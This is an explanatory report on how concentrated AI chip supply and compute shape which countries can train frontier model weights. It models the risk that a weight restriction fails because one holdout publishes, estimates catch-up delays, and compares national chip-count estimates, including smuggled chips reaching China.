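# Compute concentration and which countries can produce frontier AI model weights

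## How frontier weights are made and why few countries can make them

Training an AI model like those behind chatbots and coding agents produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). A weight restriction is a rule or agreement that stops developers from publishing or exporting weights above some level of capability. It works only while nobody can download comparable weights from elsewhere, so its success depends largely on how many countries have developers who could supply them.

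One common argument says that the number is small because the hardware is scarce. It goes in four steps:

1. Training frontier weights, meaning the weights of a model close to the most capable in the world at the time, takes a large cluster of specialised chips.
2. Large clusters need chips that only a few firms can make.
3. So only a few countries can produce frontier weights.
4. So a weight restriction has few holdouts to worry about, a holdout being a country outside the restriction whose developers could publish comparable weights.

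Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. Better training methods might reduce the size of the cluster needed. A country cut off from the best chips might be able to use a larger number of less capable ones, and developers with no chips at home can rent them abroad. Even if only a few countries can produce frontier weights, one holdout that publishes its weights may be enough to defeat a restriction, since everyone else can then download them. The frontier also moves, so a country that cannot match this year's best model may still be able to reach the fixed capability level set by a restriction.

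### Training, and how to count it

Developers make weights in two stages. In pretraining, usually the larger stage, software feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token each time, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software reinforces the behavior that scores well. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

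Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model. The usual rule of thumb, which goes back to scaling studies of 2020 and 2022 and which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out, is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 operations. Calculating how each weight should change takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

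The formula counts only "active" parameters because of mixture-of-experts models. These models split parts of each layer into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, according to *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026). This can greatly reduce the compute needed. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total but only 13 billion active, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using the total in the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about thirty. In the same list, Qwen3-8B, an ordinary "dense" model with 8 billion parameters, used more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

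Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the arithmetic a model needs, but not the memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Mixtral needs only the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model, but the hardware still has to hold all 47 billion parameters. These designs therefore relieve a shortage of fast chips more than a shortage of memory, and memory is one of the tightest parts of the supply chain.

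Published figures for training compute are also incomplete. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that no agreed standard exists and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and later post-training. Such estimates understate the compute used by a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning* includes that stage. It counts the usual 6 operations per parameter, plus one prediction pass to generate each attempted answer and another to check it against a reference model, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter for each token of the answer.

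The number of operations in a training run can be converted into chips and days. Suppose an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of the speed at which Nvidia rates its H100 for this sort of work. Trinity Large would then occupy 1,000 chips for about 38 days. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same 1,000 chips for more than ten years, or 40,000 chips for a little over three months. A model that took ten years to train would be far behind the frontier by the time it was finished, so frontier developers need clusters large enough to finish much sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the power draw for training Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth, two of the most compute-intensive models in its data, at more than 100 megawatts each.

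### The supply chain

Building a cluster begins with chip design. The leading American designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and the leading Chinese one is Huawei. The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint that compiles market shares for each layer of the industry, puts a single firm's share of accelerators at about 86 percent, while Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 60 percent. The gap is probably because Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own data centres, and sales figures can miss those chips.

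To turn a design into silicon, a factory needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto a wafer with light. The smallest feature a machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion,

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather light and k₁ covers the rest of the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. With typical optics and the same k₁, EUV prints features about three and a half times smaller. Chipmakers can push DUV further by exposing the same layer several times, at the price of more masks and more process steps. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes the Dutch company as the only manufacturer of EUV systems in the world.

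Fabrication comes next. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's. Each logic chip then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside it and supply data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM, and CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is trying to enter the market. Advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS in its version, joins the logic and memory on a thin silicon base. The packaged chips then go into a data centre, which needs fast networking, cooling and a lot of electricity.

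The shares in this table are those that Akimitsu gives for 2025. Many come from market trackers and shift from quarter to quarter.

| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | 86% (one firm) | United States; China |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 92% (Taiwan) | Taiwan |
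| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (one firm) | South Korea; United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| Cloud data centres | three large US providers | 63% (all three) | United States, and the host country |
| Power | many | none dominant | host country |

Akimitsu also measures the concentration of most of these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to a market of about 2.4 equal firms. Cloud services score 1,410, equivalent to about seven. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that their governments can deny others access to it. All the chokepoints are in chip production.

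The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed from year to year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the constraint and will stay short through 2027. It also estimates that the four big American chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Even a newcomer with money and no export ban against it would have had to wait for packaging and memory.

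No supplier can withhold electricity from the world, but getting enough of it can take years. Akimitsu cites figures showing that a new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for a grid connection, so electricity may slow the United States as much as any other country, even though it has the most chips.

### Who can say no

Authority over exports lies first with the government of the country where a supplier is based. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to ship its best EUV machines to Chinese customers. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced DUV immersion machines, and a year later it extended the rule to two older models. ASML (2024) said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American government for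 licences to export those two models. The American government had already been licensing them because it claims authority over many foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with it.

American export controls also reach memory made abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to South Korean and American companies alike. The United States is the only government that can influence nearly every step of production, but it has needed Dutch cooperation on lithography and would need Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate on any lasting restrictions.

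China also has leverage because it produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such a case is losing the supply, because gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise hardly matters.

The small number of chipmakers does not by itself explain why few countries have frontier weights. Nvidia sells abroad, so a country that cannot make accelerators can still buy a hundred thousand of them if the supplying governments allow it. Scarcity in manufacturing limits the number of capable countries only where those governments refuse, or where buyers lack the money, power or engineers. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan for most of its chips. China, the main target of the refusals, is the other large producer of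 models. In the sample that Akimitsu takes from Epoch AI, Chinese and American organisations together released 147 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, with China slightly ahead. That sample uses "frontier" loosely, since 164 models cannot all have been close to the best in the world. It fits the claim that few countries produce frontier models, but fits less well with the idea that control of the best chips decides which countries do.

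### What makes compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why governments might regulate AI through hardware. It lists four properties that distinguish compute from the data and algorithms also used to make a model.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators fills a building the size of several football fields and draws tens of megawatts. It is excludable because a chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everyone else. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply is also concentrated, as the table above shows.

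The paper qualifies several of these points. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which model is being trained there. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites, which would make it harder to spot. The paper also lists better algorithms and evasion of controls as risks.

A larger difficulty is that control over compute can stop a developer from training a model but does very little once the weights are online. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models on the same four properties and find low detectability, low quantifiability and only medium excludability. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and running one takes perhaps a few dozen chips. The value of compute control to a weight restriction therefore lies almost entirely in keeping potential holdouts from training a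 model.

### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Whether a country is a potential holdout depends on what it means to "have" compute. Sastry and colleagues note that users of AI chips more commonly rent time on them from a cloud provider than possess them. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a developer in China. Malaysia can inspect the building or cut its power, and the United States can order the company to end the contract. The developer gets the weights and can copy them to China over the internet without moving any chips.

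Counting chips by location would assign that cluster to Malaysia, and counting by ownership would assign it to the United States, but neither would show that China had gained the means to train a model. For predicting holdouts, the measure that matters is who uses the chips. This is also the hardest to observe, because shipments and company accounts leave traces of where chips went and who bought them, but a renter's identity may be known only to the renter and the chips' owner.

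## Theory: how the number of capable countries affects a restriction

Whether a weight restriction will hold depends on who uses the world's chips, how likely each capable developer is to publish, and how quickly new developers become capable. Simple models exist for the last two factors.

### One publisher is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

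Weights have the same structure. Suppose N actors could each publish, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes is (1 − p)^N, so

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1, the chance is 27 percent with 3 actors, 65 percent with 10 and 96 percent with 30. This value of p is an assumption, chosen only to show how quickly the risk rises.

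In the original model, p comes from honest mistakes. Every actor wants what is best for everyone and publishes only if it estimates that the benefits exceed the harms. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose publishing is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would do good, and with four actors the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent. Whether anyone publishes depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in a larger group.

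Having more capable countries is a curse only if publishing does harm. If publishing does good, a larger group is better, because one of them will probably publish even if several others are too cautious. People disagree about which case applies to open weights at a given level of capability. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, because it gives only the chance that a restriction fails, whether or not the restriction was a good idea.

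Developers also publish to win customers or prestige, or because their government wants them to. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that self-interest can also lead actors to the wrong decision. The remedy depends heavily on the motive, though the arithmetic is the same. Evidence about the danger may persuade a developer who has underestimated it, but will probably do less to stop one who publishes for market share.

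The same working paper proves that the chance of a mistake approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm is larger than that. In that case, nobody makes the wrong decision, however large N is. For weights, this exception would apply only to a model so obviously dangerous, including to the country that released it, that no capable government or developer would consider publishing it.

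The formula also covers only one round of decisions. If three developers each face the choice once a year for five years, with p still at 0.1, they make 15 decisions in total, and the chance that at least one publishes is 79 percent. A restriction that has to last for years therefore needs a much lower p than one that has to last for a few months.

### Who counts as one actor

The independence assumption is doubtful because laboratories under one government may not decide separately. Take ten laboratories, five in each of two countries, and keep p at 0.1 for whoever makes the decision:

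| Who controls release | Separate decisions | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory | 10 | 65% |
| One government for its five laboratories; the other five decide for themselves | 6 | 47% |
| Each government for all its laboratories | 2 | 19% |

So N includes each government that controls release and, in other countries, each laboratory. A government may be more or less willing to allow publication than its laboratories are to publish. If it decides that open weights serve the national interest, giving it control over release could raise the risk of publication.

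Decisions in different countries can also move together. A serious accident, for example, might make every developer more cautious at once. Suppose that in half of all years the political climate keeps everyone from publishing, and in the other half each actor publishes with probability 0.2. Each actor's average probability is still 0.1, but with 30 actors the chance of publication in a given year is about 50 percent, instead of the 96 percent expected if they decided independently. The simple formula overstates the risk when everyone reacts to the same events. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real agents have overlapping information and may not know how many others there are, as would happen if some actors secretly rented foreign chips.

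National law moves the problem from laboratories to governments. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every laboratory obeys its own government, the nation that judges the initiative most favourably is the one most likely to allow it. They propose that all who could act decide jointly, for instance by majority vote. They cite a precedent from 1974, when American researchers agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. That pause lasted months and involved one profession, so it is weak evidence about how rival governments would behave over many years. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations voting on a climate-engineering project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result. A country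 that refuses to join a weight restriction is in the same position as that nation.

Any capable country can block an agreement that takes effect only if all of them join. If ten countries would each join independently with probability 0.9, all ten would join only about 35 percent of the time.

Belfield (2024) is more optimistic about governing a small number of actors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he argues that international governance of frontier AI can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He also notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls.

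With p at 0.1, though, the chance of publication is 41 percent for five actors and 65 percent for ten. Keeping the total risk for ten actors below 10 percent would require each to have a p of about 0.01. A small number of actors may help mainly because governments can bargain with each one separately and lower its p. Belfield proposes doing this by allowing only countries that accept international safeguards to import advanced chips. Countries that make their own chips would have much less reason to comply than those that need foreign ones. He accepts that much better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

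### Why the number grows

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a short list of capable actors tends to get longer. They start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the work they did, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. The model combines the two in a chain,

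performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, with two results. A given performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so those who could already train good models can now train better ones (the performance effect).

Their example has three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second and the individual after a third. By then, the large investor has models far better than the one that first had Capability X.

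Compute concentration can keep the most capable models restricted even if any fixed level of capability eventually spreads. The actor with the most compute keeps reaching new capabilities first, so a rule covering only the world's best models might hold for decades. In that time, every capability the rule once covered could become available to anyone.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a similar contrast between the number of models above a fixed compute threshold and the number near the largest training run. Kumar and Manning projected total spending on training compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expect 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 2 publicly available ones in April 2025. In their median forecast, the number of new models within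 a factor of ten of the largest run so far stays at about 14 to 16 a year. One developer can release several models, so these counts do not show how many countries can produce them. As algorithms improve, developers can also match an older model with less compute, so a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP should spread faster than models of that size.

Whether protecting the frontier is enough depends on the danger. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen becomes dangerous once its weights are public, and better models elsewhere may not help much. Against cyberattacks, defenders with a better model might find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this defence could work in cybersecurity but doubt it would work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

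*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, both of whom benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, the gap between them eventually closes. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Two measures of the same models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The success rate on one-hour tasks cannot exceed 100 percent, so the poorer developer eventually catches up, but the length of task that a model can complete half the time has no upper limit, so the richer developer can stay ahead permanently.

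A weight restriction set at a fixed capability level is like the measure with a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, under such a measure, compute controls delay a rival but do not hold it back permanently, provided that its own chips or algorithms keep improving exponentially.

Convergence can take years to start. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) modelled the gap in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, between two developers who begin with the same budget, after one starts increasing its spending about 3.6-fold a year. That developer's advantage grows, peaks and then shrinks, because each multiplication of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The peak comes a little over three years after the budgets separate under their preferred scaling law, and about ten years after under an older one. They are unsure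 whether the result applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills that are not in human text, or to competitive settings, where a tiny advantage may decide who wins.

### How long a compute gap lasts

The delay for a fixed capability follows from three numbers. Suppose the leader first reaches the capability with a training run of C operations, and the holdout's largest run at that moment has 1/k as much compute. The holdout's largest run then grows by a factor g each year, and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor e each year (here e is just a label, not the mathematical constant). After t years,

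holdout's largest run = (C ÷ k) × gᵗ

compute needed = C ÷ eᵗ

The holdout reaches the capability when the two are equal, which happens when (g × e)ᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln(g × e)

All the inputs in this table are assumptions for illustration. Later sections take up measured values of e and the measured lags between models.

| Compute gap (k) | Yearly growth in the holdout's compute (g) | Yearly fall in compute needed (e) | Delay |
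|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 1.05 years |
| 25 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1 (no growth) | 3 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1 (no growth) | 1.5 | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1 (no growth) | 1 (no fall) | never |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so when g and e are both 3, making the gap ten times larger adds only about a year. With those values and a gap of 10, stopping the holdout's compute from growing delays it as much as widening the gap to 100. Controls that keep working for years therefore matter more than a large initial lead.

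An older projection fits the formula fairly well. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips could pay about ten times as much to train a given model. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which makes e about 2.5 to 2.8. With k at 10 and no growth in the holdout's compute, the formula gives 2.2 to 2.5 years, close to CNAS's projection of two to three. This is only a consistency check, since both calculations assume that better algorithms stay available to everyone.

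The leader's later growth does not appear in the formula. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the holdout's twofold, starting from a gap of 10, with e at 3. The holdout reaches today's frontier in 1.3 years. Five years from now the gap will have grown to 320, and the holdout will need another 3.2 years to reach that year's frontier. The holdout keeps falling further behind, but it eventually reaches every level the leader has reached.

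The delay also determines how fast N rises. If one actor can train a certain model in the first year, three in the second and ten in the third, they make 14 decisions about whether to publish it. If p is 0.1 for each decision, the chance that somebody has published the model by the end of the third year is 77 percent. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect pauses in development to work only while few actors have the capability.

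### What the formula leaves out

The calculation leaves out some factors that would shorten the delay. A holdout can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If that cut the compute needed to a fifth, a tenfold gap would shrink to a twofold one, and with g and e at 3 the delay would fall from about a year to about four months. If the leader publishes its own weights, or a spy steals them, the delay disappears.

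A holdout that has to rediscover methods the leader keeps secret, however, has a lower e than the leader. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues observe that new methods now spread more through leaks, parallel invention and staff changing jobs. Fogelson and colleagues add that much algorithmic progress seems to help large training runs more than small ones, so a rate measured at the frontier may be too high for a holdout with less compute.

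None of the three numbers fully accounts for talent. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as had been available before. A country with very good researchers may therefore need less compute than its rivals, and one with plenty of chips but few experienced engineers may not manage a large training run.

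A gap would exclude a holdout permanently only if g × e stayed at 1 or below, or if progress stopped before the gap closed. For example, if better algorithms could never cut the compute needed by more than a factor of five, and the holdout's compute never grew, a tenfold gap would never close. A country with no usable chips would also be shut out, unless its developers could rent a cluster abroad.

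## Chip counts: where the world's AI compute is

The number of possible holdouts depends on how many countries have enough chips to train a model near the frontier. Nobody keeps a complete list of the world's AI chips, so researchers use company accounts, customs records, public announcements and satellite images to estimate where they are. All the estimates put the United States far ahead and China second. They differ by a factor of three on China's share, mainly because researchers count different things.

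### How researchers count

Company accounts are the best source for the world total. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models and divides by estimated prices to get chip counts. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (two generations of its chips) through October 2025. In Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the Nvidia figures are the most reliable, and the Amazon figures are the least reliable because the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

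Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

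Financial accounts show who bought the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. They can also include chips that aren't running yet, because a chipmaker may book a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, months before the chip is used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and use is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

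Customs records are better evidence of where chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with domestic production figures and estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The 72 percent does not confirm the similar 71 percent above, because American companies own many chips in other countries and the United States contains many chips that belong to other firms.

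Customs data is a weak guide to where AI chips are because its categories weren't designed for AI. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from a trade-statistics site, has to use a code for processors in general as a stand-in for AI chips, and Hong Kong leads its list of importers because traders there ship so many chips onward. Chip import figures also leave out chips inside finished goods. AEI's *How does semiconductor trade work*, from a Washington think tank, assumes that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, but American customs recorded only 3 percent of world chip imports in 2023. Most of the missing chips probably arrived inside servers, phones and other products.

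A third method is to list known clusters. In a register that Epoch AI compiled from announcements and press reports, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. The register omits clusters that Epoch AI could not find, which matters most for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses this data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The entries for planned sites can overstate capacity, because many are rough conversions from a promised number of megawatts and the sites may never open.

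Satellite images can provide an independent check on a single site. They show construction, cooling equipment and power supply, but not the chips.

### Why China's share is 5, 10, 11 or 15 percent

The 5 percent figure has the narrowest definition. It covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, plus those made by Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips, foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, and chips made by smaller Chinese companies.

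*How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates most of these separately. This table adds them up for roughly the end of 2025, using Epoch's median for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's figures for the rest.

| What the count includes | Amount added (H100-equivalents) | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
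| Other Chinese chipmakers | 0.20 million | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 2.03 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 3.05 million | 15% |

The third row, which covers all the chips inside China, is close to Epoch's estimate of 10 percent from customs data. The match is encouraging but rough, because the two estimates cover somewhat different periods and customs data may miss smuggled chips.

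The 11 percent figure measures electrical power instead of computing capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, gets 11.5 percent in gigawatts from the same ownership data that gives China about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. The share is higher in gigawatts because Chinese chips need more than twice as much power for the same work. Gigawatts are the better unit for planning a power grid, but they overstate China's capacity to train models.

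The register's 15 percent matches the last row of the table only by coincidence. The register's figure dates from May 2025, before another half-year of heavy American buying, and covers only clusters that Epoch knew about. It could be too high or too low for China, because the register is missing American clusters as well as Chinese ones.

ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is slightly lower than the table's total because ChinaTalk uses a smaller figure for smuggling. In a companion article, ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating from the work that Chinese chips do, such as running chatbots and recommending videos. That result depends heavily on the assumption that only 20 percent of China's chips are busy at any moment. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total anywhere from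 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure.

Totals also go out of date quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, again counting smuggled and rented chips. The rest of the world was also buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country can more than double its stock and still lose share.

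The dispute over China's share makes only a modest difference for a weight restriction. Dividing the American 72 percent by the Chinese 10 gives a compute gap of about 7, and dividing 71 by 5 gives about 14. The previous section's delay formula turns these gaps into delays of about eleven and fourteen months, if each year the holdout's compute triples and the compute needed falls to a third. The formula requires the size of the largest training runs, which national totals only approximate, but doubling the gap adds less than four months.

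### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of the chips in China. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled.

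Epoch's final estimate averages the simulated outcomes of two methods. The first, on the export side, added up the chips that indictments and news reports allege went missing or went on to China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of the trade comes to light. The median result was 530,000. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers. Its median was 700,000.

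Each side's range spans about a factor of ten, so their overlap is not very surprising. The export-side estimate depends most on the detection rate. If only 10 percent of the trade came to light instead of 25 percent, the estimate would be two and a half times as large. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips: an American indictment of employees of Supermicro, a server maker, and press reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

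ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both this estimate and Epoch's calculation for the Chinese side build on an earlier CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, so they aren't independent. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells.

Trade statistics provide some separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. At the prices and chip types in the Supermicro case, that would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as countries recording the origin of the same goods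 differently, so the difference supports the claim that smuggling is large but doesn't establish how large.

The total may overstate how useful smuggled chips are for training. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that rate, a buyer would need more than a hundred orders to build a cluster of 32,000. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, though it is unclear how much trouble this causes.

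### From chips to training runs

The Trinity Large example assumed chips running at about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. That rated speed is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Dividing a run's training compute by this figure gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in 90 days.

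| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 1.6% |

The number of chips needed could be lower or higher than the table shows. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many, and one who can train mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, may also need far fewer. But the table covers only one successful run, not the experiments before it, and assumes that all the chips work as a single cluster. Huawei's chips may also fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

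Even on the narrowest count, China's chips could carry out more than thirty 10²⁶ FLOP training runs at once. A national share of 5 percent therefore does not rule out a large training run, but it limits how many such runs a country's developers can attempt, how many experiments they can do first, and how many users they can serve in the meantime.

### The largest sites

The biggest known data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, call Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

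Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track the site from land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of a third AI building in August 2026. By then the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Its computing equipment drew about 170 megawatts, and the whole project had cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch expects the site to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

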